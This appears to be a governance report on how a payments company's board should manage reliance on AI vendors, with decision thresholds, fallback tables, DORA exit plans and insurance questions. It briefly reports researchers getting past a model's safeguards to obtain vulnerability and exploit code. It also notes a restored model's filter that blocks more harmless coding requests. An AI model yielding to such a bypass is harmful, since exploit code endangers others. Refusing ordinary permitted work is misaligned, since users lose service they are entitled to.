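Averaging losses assumes that the company can absorb each one. Larkfield would survive losing the $40 million, which is half its yearly profit. But no later saving would make up for bankruptcy, or for a leak that revealed to a foreign government which exiles were receiving money from home. For harms like these, the directors could require a suspension after any specific and credible warning, without an estimate of probability.

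The rule also holds only if the fallback is safe. If the fallback has a probability q of causing an equally large loss, Larkfield should switch only when p is greater than C / L + q. If a hastily connected second vendor has a q of 2 per cent, the threshold rises from 1.25 to 3.25 per cent. Human staff also carry some risk, since temporary workers with access to payment records can steal them or take bribes.

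Deciding when to restart is harder than deciding to stop, because a vendor's reassurance may not bring the probability below 1.25 per cent, and Larkfield could end up paying $0.5 million a week indefinitely. The board should list in advance what it needs before a restart, such as an explanation of how the intruder got in, an outside investigator's confirmation that the intruder is gone, and new keys. If the vendor has not supplied these after four weeks, management should propose a permanent replacement.

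### Who may give the order

Stopping an agent should take less authority than restarting it. The sample powers below would work alongside Larkfield's thresholds for calling directors.

| Order | Who may give it | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut an agent's permissions | The engineer on duty | The head of security |
| Suspend one agent | The security manager on duty | The head of security |
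| Suspend all use of the vendor | The head of security or the chief executive, each acting alone | The chief executive, with the committee chair's agreement |
| Leave the vendor | The board | The board |

The head of support should have a say in how the fallback works but no veto over the suspension, because their targets depend on the agent. The Irish directors need their own power to stop their company from using the agent, whatever the parent decides.

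Delaware law does not require a written rule like this, but directors who adopt one and then ignore it could hurt themselves in court. If they overruled a suspension to protect the quarter's results, a shareholder could show that they knew their own standard for suspending a vendor and chose not to follow it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Two American disputes in 2026 showed how suddenly a company can lose access to an AI model. Neither involved an attack by a foreign state, and the vendor's systems kept working in both.

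At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The same day, it announced that it was cutting off every customer's access to both models (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its later post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

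The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says weaker models could do the same, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

The customers had done nothing wrong, and the vendor could not warn them because it had received no warning itself. No one could predict how long the suspension would last. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) that he expected a settlement within 48 hours.

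The damage to customers was probably limited. Few companies could have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days it had been available, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026), a law firm's commentary, nevertheless argues that a board with no reporting on its dependence on a single model "has a Caremark problem". The Delaware cases don't support a claim that strong, because losing a supplier is normally a business risk and not a breach of the law.

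When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it had also added a filter that blocks more harmless coding requests than before. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests, so a company that had tested its coding agent on Fable 5 would get some answers from a different model. Larkfield should repeat its tests before it returns to any suspended model. Anthropic restored access through its own services before access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so customers who used those cloud hosts had to wait longer.

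Similar orders may become more common. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement as a fragile truce. In July, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model suspended in a "loss-of-control scenario". Frantz Ward reports that the bill's press release cites the Fable 5 suspension as a precedent.

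### The supply-chain-risk designation

The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic threatened some customers' right to use a service that was working normally. Anthropic had refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, "effective immediately". He gave his own department up to six months to change suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. In March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

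The courts then disagreed. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under one statute was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. The department may therefore bar contractors from using Claude in their work for it, though the ruling does not ban Claude across the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit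 Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

Contractors could pay to replace Claude in March, though a court might make the change unnecessary, or wait and risk having to replace it in a hurry after September. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that some contractors may have to find every direct or indirect use of Anthropic's products in government work, report it, and end it if the department tells them to. A contractor would cope best if it could remove Claude from work on one contract and keep using it elsewhere.

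Customers needed different fallbacks in the two disputes. A Fable 5 customer could have kept working by switching to an older Claude model. Switching would not help a defence contractor, because the designation covers the company's products rather than a single version.

### Choosing a fallback

A break-in by a state would rule out more of the options, since customers could no longer trust the vendor's machines.

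| Fallback | When it works | When it fails | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older version from the same vendor | Only the newest model is unavailable or suspect | An intruder has reached the vendor's systems, or the law bars the vendor | Recent tests, and a check that the vendor isn't about to retire it |
| Another vendor | The trouble is confined to the first vendor | Both depend on the same host or software | A contract, reserved capacity, separate keys and its own tests |
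| A model run in-house | The company can't trust or reach any outside service | The model is too weak for the job, or the company's own machines fail | Hardware, checked weights and trained engineers |
| Human staff | The work is too sensitive for any model | There is more work than people | Trained staff with suitable access |
| No service | Delay does little harm | Customers need urgent help | A public notice and a list of priorities |

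The coding agent is easier to suspend than customer support, because Larkfield's engineers can postpone some projects. At six minutes per enquiry, 4,000 support enquiries a day take 400 hours, or 50 people working eight hours each. If Larkfield has 20 trained people, they can answer 1,600 enquiries a day, and the other 2,400 join the queue. The board should decide in advance that customers with missing money come first.

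### Why a second vendor may fail too

Two vendors may depend on the same cloud host. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. If Larkfield bought both its main model and its fallback through Amazon, an intruder at Amazon could affect both. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says Anthropic has deliberately spread its computing over several hosts. This protects Anthropic if one host fails, but it also makes Anthropic more likely to share a host with Larkfield's second vendor.

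An attacker who corrupts software that makes it easy to switch between two vendors, such as the LiteLLM package, may get the keys to both. Governments can also restrict several vendors at once. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners during the Fable 5 suspension.

EU supervisors have some power over this concentration, but only at providers they have designated as critical, such as Amazon's cloud business. They assess whether customers can move their data and applications elsewhere, and they can recommend contract terms that prevent a single point of failure. DORA lets them impose penalty payments on a provider that withholds information or obstructs an inspection, but not on one that rejects a recommendation.

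A second vendor is of little use in an emergency unless Larkfield has prepared it. Instructions written for one model can produce different behaviour in another, so the support agent might start promising refunds it can't give. Engineers in a hurry may also grant the new agent wider permissions than the old one had. Larkfield could send the second vendor 2 per cent of its enquiries, or 80 a day, to keep the connection working and reveal problems early. But a second company would then receive customers' records every day.

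### The exit plans that DORA requires

The law requires Larkfield's Irish subsidiary to plan how it would leave its vendor, because it has classed payment enquiries as a critical function. Article 28(8) of DORA requires exit strategies for technology services that support such functions, and these strategies must consider that a supplier may fail or its service may decline, according to Unified Compliance's *Establish, implement, and maintain an exit plan*. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming clients. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move its data securely, as Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026) summarises.

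A supporting regulation, reproduced in Advisera's *CDR 2024-1773 Article 10*, requires a documented exit plan for each contract and periodic tests of that plan. The plan must consider a persistent interruption, failed or inappropriate service, and an unexpected end to the contract. None of these clearly covers a service that keeps working normally while a spy reads the requests, so the Irish directors should add that case.

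DORA also requires the contract to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves. That helps in a commercial dispute, but it would not have helped a Fable 5 customer, because a government order overrides a contract. After a break-in, Larkfield may not want the vendor to continue for another day. The subsidiary therefore needs one plan for leaving over several months and another for stopping the same day.

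Many firms may have tested only whether they can restore a system within one supplier's service. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* points out that such a test provides very little evidence about a forced move to another supplier. Better evidence would include a named replacement system, a named person in charge of the move, and a plan for transferring the firm's data and checking its controls again.

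The American parent has no equivalent legal duty; there is only advice. In *The AI Supply Chain Risk*, an article for the Information Security Forum, Durbin (2026) advises boards to ask whether the company can leave an AI provider without disrupting the business, and to have alternative suppliers or manual overrides ready.

### A board exercise

Directors can test these plans in an afternoon by working through a fictional break-in. The committee, the chief executive, the head of security, the general counsel and the chair of the Irish board should take part. Someone from outside management should write the scenario and reveal it one step at a time.

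| Time in the story | What the players learn | What they must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 07:00 | The vendor has found an intruder on the machines that run the model | Whether to suspend both agents, and who gives the order |
| Saturday, 11:00 | Only 14 support staff can work this weekend | Which customers get help first |
| Sunday | The second vendor uses the same cloud host, which is now checking its own systems | Whether to switch anyway |
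| Tuesday | The vendor says the service is safe but won't share the investigator's report | Whether to restart |
| Week three | A reviewer finds a suspicious change that the coding agent made five weeks ago | How much older code to check, and whether to leave the vendor |

The last step matters because suspending an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. If the coding agent made 60 changes a week, after five weeks the engineers would have 300 changes to review while also writing new code by hand.

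Larkfield should also switch off the support agent for a full working day, because a discussion can't show whether the fallback works. According to Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, DORA's simplified rules require even the small firms they cover to test their continuity plans at least once a year. A yearly test would suit Larkfield too. Staff should record how long the switch took, how many customers waited and what the day cost. If they estimate from the test that a week on the fallback would cost $1.2 million instead of $0.5 million, the suspension threshold rises from 1.25 to 3 per cent, and the directors should approve the new figure.

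## Whether board duties make companies more secure

Larkfield's directors are more likely to approve a yearly test of the fallback if they fear what will happen when the fallback fails. Legal duties, shareholder suits, insurers and investors are supposed to create some of that fear. Researchers have studied for about a decade whether companies with more attentive boards suffer fewer breaches, and the early results seemed to show that they suffer more.

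### Technology committees and reported breaches

*The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2018) covers breaches reported between 2005 and 2014. Companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year than companies without one. Most of the difference came from young committees and from attacks by outsiders. As a committee grew older, its company became less likely to report a breach.

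Haislip, Lim and Pinsker (2017), in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, found a similar pattern from 2005 to 2013 among companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small US companies. Technology committees and chief executives with IT expertise were associated with more reported breaches, while finance chiefs with IT expertise were associated with fewer. These findings rest on few cases. The data contained 127 cases of a company reporting a breach in a particular year. In about five of them the company had a technology committee, and in about four it had a finance chief with IT expertise.

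A committee could raise the number of breaches a company reports while reducing the number it suffers. Suppose 100 companies suffer 20 breaches a year, notice half and report those 10. They then set up committees that pay for better defences and monitoring. If they now suffer 16 breaches and notice three-quarters of them, they report 12. Both research teams favour this kind of explanation, but neither could observe the breaches that nobody noticed.

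Breaches may also lead boards to set up committees. Frank's doctoral dissertation, *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, covers 1,080 breaches between 2004 and 2021. Most of the board arrangements she studied were associated with more breaches, which she attributes to companies reorganising after an attack. Other research supports her explanation. *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021) reports that companies advertise for more security staff in the quarters after a breach, and a study summarised by the American Accounting Association found that breached companies are more likely to write IT oversight into their audit committees' charters.

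Frank then controlled for each company's lasting characteristics, which in effect compares a company with itself at different times. In this comparison, companies had fewer breaches when they had a cybersecurity committee. This is the most encouraging result for committees, but the committees may not have caused it. A company may hire a better head of security in the same year it sets up a committee, and the data can't separate the two effects. A company that sets up a committee after an unusually bad year would also probably have a better year next, whatever its board did.

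### Whether directors need to be experts

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* examines directors with IT degrees at 3,811 US public companies between 2010 and 2021. Companies with a higher proportion of these directors reported fewer attacks through phishing, badly configured systems and unauthorised access. The proportion was not significantly linked to malware attacks or the total number of breaches.

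Only about one director in a thousand had an IT degree, so the results depend on a few boards. In the study, a rise of one percentage point in the proportion of such directors is associated with 6 per cent fewer phishing attacks. Replacing one member of a ten-person board with an IT graduate raises the proportion by ten points, which on the same estimate would mean 60 per cent fewer attacks. One new director is unlikely to achieve that, so something else about these companies probably explains part of the difference.

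Company size may also matter. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, which covers Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018, reports that a chief executive's IT experience and a board's ties to technology companies reduced the likelihood of a breach at larger companies, compared with smaller ones.

For *Inexpert Supervision*, a field study in the journal Management Science, researchers interviewed 20 directors and 18 security executives and consultants. Directors without expertise often asked superficial questions such as "How are we doing?" and relied on the head of security to teach them how to oversee his or her work. They were less likely than expert directors to notice when that person filtered the bad news. These directors thought they were doing an adequate job, but the researchers concluded that their oversight was mostly symbolic, even when they did the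 same things as expert directors.

Jeffrey Proudfoot and Stuart Madnick, who interviewed more than 75 directors and executives, agree in Harvard Business Review (2026) that boards lack cybersecurity expertise. In one study they cite, only one of 239 directors on cybersecurity committees had a formal education in the subject, and 16 had relevant practical experience. But they think recruiting experts is a poor use of effort, because the field changes too fast for even a technical director to keep up. They would have directors concentrate on choosing a good head of security and judging that person's work, with help from outside consultants.

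The disagreement is about whether a director who doesn't understand security can tell a good head of security from a confident one. Watching the head of security run a practice incident would help. If the support agent is supposed to stop within two hours and it takes nine, a director needs no technical training to see the problem. A practice incident is less useful for finding out whether the vendor has a spy inside, and a director with security expertise would be little better than the others at detecting one.

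### What the SEC's 2023 rules changed

The SEC's rules let researchers compare the same market before and after a change in the law. The clearest effect is that companies now disclose breaches far more quickly after discovering them, as Bell (2026) found in a doctoral thesis, *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets*. Bell also found that companies' first filings are shorter and less specific, though companies more often discuss whether the incident is material and file an update.

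The law firm Paul Hastings counted 75 disclosures by 48 companies between December 2023 and October 2024, and reported a 60 per cent rise in disclosed incidents, according to IT Brew (2025). Fewer than 10 per cent of the disclosures described the incident's material effects, CyberScoop reports. A rise in disclosures, like a rise in the breaches that technology committees report, does not show that the number of attacks rose.

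Counting filings under the new Item 1.05 would also be misleading. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) classified filings by their content rather than their official heading and found 309 about cyber incidents, of which only 48 used Item 1.05. About two-thirds of those filed after Item 1.05 took effect still used other headings.

Disclosure could improve security indirectly if investors or shoppers punished companies for breaches. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, found that share prices fell by an average of 3.07 per cent around 54 Item 1.05 filings, measured from the day before the filing to five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49 per cent on average, while shares in larger companies rose by 0.43 per cent. Block did not adjust for market-wide movements,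 and counted repeated filings by one company as separate incidents, although some may have been updates on the same attack. If the pattern is real, the largest companies, which hold the most data, have the least to fear from investors. Shoppers may not react much either. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no evidence that Home Depot, a US retailer, lost sales after a large breach.

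The annual description of board oversight seems to matter even less to investors. Haapamäki and Sihvonen, in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, analysed 3,440 of the first descriptions, from 2024. The information was mostly new, and the typical company more than doubled what it wrote about cybersecurity, adding 29 sentences. About 5 per cent of this text, or one or two sentences per company, concerned the oversight of suppliers. Share prices and trading volumes did not respond measurably to how long or specific the descriptions were.

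According to the University of Vaasa, where Haapamäki works, the main benefits seem to be inside companies, which now document more and make cyber risks more visible to senior managers. That is plausible, since someone has to find out what the board does before describing it. No one yet knows whether companies that write these descriptions suffer fewer breaches.

### The CrowdStrike suits

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security software company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows computers worldwide. The failure spread from one supplier to its customers, much as a state's attack on an AI vendor could, although no attacker was involved. The case therefore gives some idea of what shareholder suits do after such an event.

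Shareholders led by New York State's comptroller sued CrowdStrike, saying it had hidden inadequate testing from investors. Insurance Journal's *CrowdStrike Defeats Shareholder Lawsuit Over Huge Software Outage* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Texas, Robert Pitman, dismissed the suit in January 2026 because the shareholders had not plausibly shown that many of the company's statements were false or that it intended to deceive. Their allegation that executives put speed before everything else was not enough to prevent the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Law's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026).

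In a separate derivative suit, shareholders made similar accusations against CrowdStrike's directors and executives on the company's behalf. They dropped the suit on 14 April 2026, after the deadline for appealing against Pitman's decision had passed, according to Bloomberg Law's *CrowdStrike Shareholders Drop Board Suit Over Massive IT Outage* (2026). No judge ruled on whether the board had overseen testing properly.

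The defendants were the supplier's directors, so the case puts no direct pressure on a customer's board. Larkfield's shareholders would find it harder to win a suit, because they would have to blame directors for another company's failure and, in Delaware, prove bad faith. The fear of a suit may still make boards keep better minutes, but it is a weak reason to spend money on a fallback.

### Insurance against state attacks

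Insurers could push companies harder than shareholders do, because each year they can raise prices or refuse cover. Patrick Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, writes that cyber insurers now ask about AI when companies renew, and that weak answers can affect price and cover. An insurer can check whether Larkfield limits its agents' access, but it can't see the vendor's defences any better than Larkfield can.

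Some cyber insurance policies also exclude the state attacks that worry the board. Since 31 March 2023, Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers sell cyber policies, has required new and renewed stand-alone cyber policies to exclude losses from certain state-backed attacks. At a minimum, the exclusion must cover attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. Insurers can choose broader wording, and the strictest model clause from the Lloyd's Market Association excludes losses from any state cyber operation, however small.

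| Event | Policy with the minimum exclusion | Policy that excludes every state operation |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals steal Larkfield's requests from the vendor | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| A state steals the same requests | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| A state stops the vendor's service for a week, with no wider harm to the country | Often covered, up to a lower limit for suppliers' failures | Probably not covered |
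| A state attack through the vendor disables hospitals and payments nationwide | Not covered | Not covered |

These are general expectations, and each case depends on the policy's wording. A policy may also cover only the suppliers it names or defines, so Larkfield should check that its policy includes the model vendor and the cloud host.

Insurers have a serious reason for the exclusion. An attack on one AI vendor, unlike a fire at one shop, could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. An insurer that promised to pay them all might go bankrupt and be unable to pay any of them. Customers therefore bear the cost of the largest attacks unless a government decides to help.

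The exclusions also create disputes over who was responsible for an attack. The insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies, and governments can take months to name an attacker or never do so. After the 2017 NotPetya attack, which Western governments blamed on Russia, the drug company Merck spent years in court against insurers that relied on older war exclusions in its property policies. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, on losses the company put at about $1.4 billion, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. Newer clauses address cyber operations directly, so a customer could not count on the same result.

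### Exclusions for AI

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. These policies mainly cover injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation. They seldom cover data breaches, so Larkfield would lose little cover against spies, but it might lose cover if the support agent defamed a merchant.

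The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion that matters more to directors. It removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI, and is for directors' and officers' insurance, among other policies. In Delaware, a company can generally pay its directors' legal costs in a derivative suit, but not a settlement or damages they owe to the company, which insurance normally pays. If Larkfield's policy contained this exclusion, its directors might have to pay a settlement over the AI agents with their own money.

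Such an exclusion would make directors more afraid of personal liability without making their legal duty any clearer. Some would ask better questions about the agents, but others might refuse useful and fairly safe projects or decline to join the board. Larkfield's general counsel should read the policy wording before each renewal and tell the directors what coverage has been removed.

### Investors' votes

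Most large investors hold shares in thousands of companies and can't study every board. Many buy voting recommendations from two proxy advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. Under its published policy, Glass Lewis may recommend voting against directors if a cyberattack has materially harmed a company and the board's oversight, response or disclosure was inadequate. It treats AI oversight similarly, and generally makes no recommendation on it unless something has gone wrong. ISS may oppose directors for a material failure of risk oversight.

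These policies punish boards after harm has occurred, and usually mildly. After criminals stole millions of card numbers from the retailer Target, ISS recommended in 2014 that shareholders vote against seven of its ten directors, but shareholders re-elected all ten. Such recommendations may also lose influence, since Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would stop issuing its standard voting recommendations in 2027 and instead help clients apply their own policies.

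Shareholders can act before an incident through SEC Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to put qualifying shareholder proposals to a vote. A person who has held $2,000 of shares for three years can submit one. Larkfield's shareholders could, for example, ask for a yearly report on the company's dependence on its AI vendor. Most such proposals are not binding, but a large vote is embarrassing to ignore. A 2024 proposal for Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines for AI won more than a third of the vote.

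On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding its rule on shareholder proposals. According to National Law Review, it argues that Congress never gave it the power to decide which proposals shareholders may bring, and that state law and companies' own documents should decide this. It also thinks people now use the rule for purposes other than its original one. Under a related change, management could more easily vote other shareholders' proxies against a proposal that arrives outside the rule, unless those shareholders tick a box to prevent it. The rule stays in force for the 2026–27 season.

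Rescission would remove an easy way for small shareholders to raise the subject, though large investors could still call the chair. It would probably weaken security only modestly, because few proposals concern suppliers' defences and shareholders know even less about the vendor than the board does.

### Preventing an attack and limiting it

All these pressures fall on Larkfield, which can't prevent an attack on its vendor and can only limit the harm to itself. If a break-in at the vendor has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year and would cost Larkfield $6 million, the expected loss is $300,000 a year.

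| Change | Chance of a break-in | Cost to Larkfield | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $6 million | $300,000 |
| The vendor improves its defences | 2% | $6 million | $120,000 |
| Larkfield sends less data and limits its agents | 5% | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Both | 2% | $1 million | $20,000 |

Larkfield's own measures save it more than the vendor's would. But if the vendor has 10,000 similar customers, its improvement saves them $180,000 a year each, or $1.8 billion in total. No single customer would pay for such an improvement, and 10,000 customers would struggle to pool the money. The vendor might not pay either, because it bears little of its customers' losses. Meson cites a market analysis in which 88 per cent of AI vendors capped their liability at the monthly subscription fee.

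The three main views on who should have the legal duty differ partly because their supporters are thinking about different columns of this table.

### The case for leaving directors' duties as they are

In the SolarWinds case, Vice Chancellor Glasscock treated spending on cyber defence as a business decision. His reasoning supports leaving directors' duties unchanged. Directors who knowingly ignore a specific warning still breach their present duty.

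It is also not obvious that AI needs a new standard. According to Meson's summary, the legal scholar Pierluigi Matera argues that AI does not change the duty of oversight, only the evidence of good faith. Directors need not understand how a model works, but they must try to supervise the company's reliance on an opaque system. Meson goes further and calls every decision to deploy AI "a Caremark event". That is too strong for an AI marketing assistant, and Meson also says that the strictest form of the duty depends on how critical the system is.

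Proudfoot and Madnick add a practical argument against more rules. They found that companies large enough to have a board get little or no value from cybersecurity regulation, because regulators are slow and often badly placed to define good practice. They think the prospect of disruption and lost business already gives companies enough reason to act.

Relying on that prospect is a problem because much of the harm falls on customers. A board that acts in good faith but counts only its own company's losses could decide to do nothing without violating Delaware law. The share-price and sales figures above also suggest that large companies sometimes avoid even their own share of the damage.

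### The case for specific duties

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the existing law closest to a specific board duty to oversee dependence on AI vendors, though it covers all technology suppliers and applies only to financial firms. In Britain, Baronesses Kidron and Ludford have sought to make executives personally liable for cybersecurity more generally. Supporters of such liability can argue that a duty that punishes only bad faith doesn't reach careless boards, which are probably far more common than dishonest ones. A rule that requires directors to review critical suppliers at least puts the subject on the board's agenda.

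There is some evidence that boards respond to this sort of pressure. EY (2024) found that 81 per cent of Fortune 100 companies had made their audit committee responsible for cybersecurity, up from 61 per cent in 2018. The increase began well before the SEC's rules, so expectations and bad publicity may have caused much of it. Such changes might reduce breaches, if cybersecurity committees caused the improvement that Frank found.

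*Inexpert Supervision* is the hardest evidence for this side to answer. If directors without expertise can hold the same meetings as experts and achieve little, a law that requires the meetings will produce more of them without necessarily improving security. Requiring every board to appoint an expert would not solve this quickly, because there are too few experts. A duty based on results would be harder to satisfy with formalities. For example, a regulator could require a company to show how many customers' records a compromised model could reach, and then test the answer.

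### The case for putting the burden on vendors and governments

Anne Neuberger, the former US deputy national security adviser, wants more required of the vendors. A customer such as a payments company can't vet the vendor's staff, isolate its servers or catch foreign spies, so a duty on the customer's directors to prevent these attacks would punish them for something they can't control. An improvement at a vendor protects every customer, including small ones with no security department. Only governments have the intelligence to know which states are trying to get in. Anthropic says that protecting the most powerful models requires government and industry to cooperate, although it may say so partly because it hopes for public money.

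This view is right about prevention, and the liability caps strengthen the case for it. A vendor that owes each customer only a month's fee after a break-in has too little reason to spend as much on security as the customers' losses would justify. A legal minimum, or liability that vendors could not contract out of, would partly correct this.

There are still reasons for customers to have duties. RAND's highest security level included measures that were not yet feasible in 2024, so a determined state could still breach a well-regulated vendor. If vendors had to pay for everything, customers would also have less reason to be careful about what they send. Larkfield knows, as its vendor can't, that its support agent needs ten transactions and receives 300. It can change the setting this week without waiting for a new law or a safer vendor.
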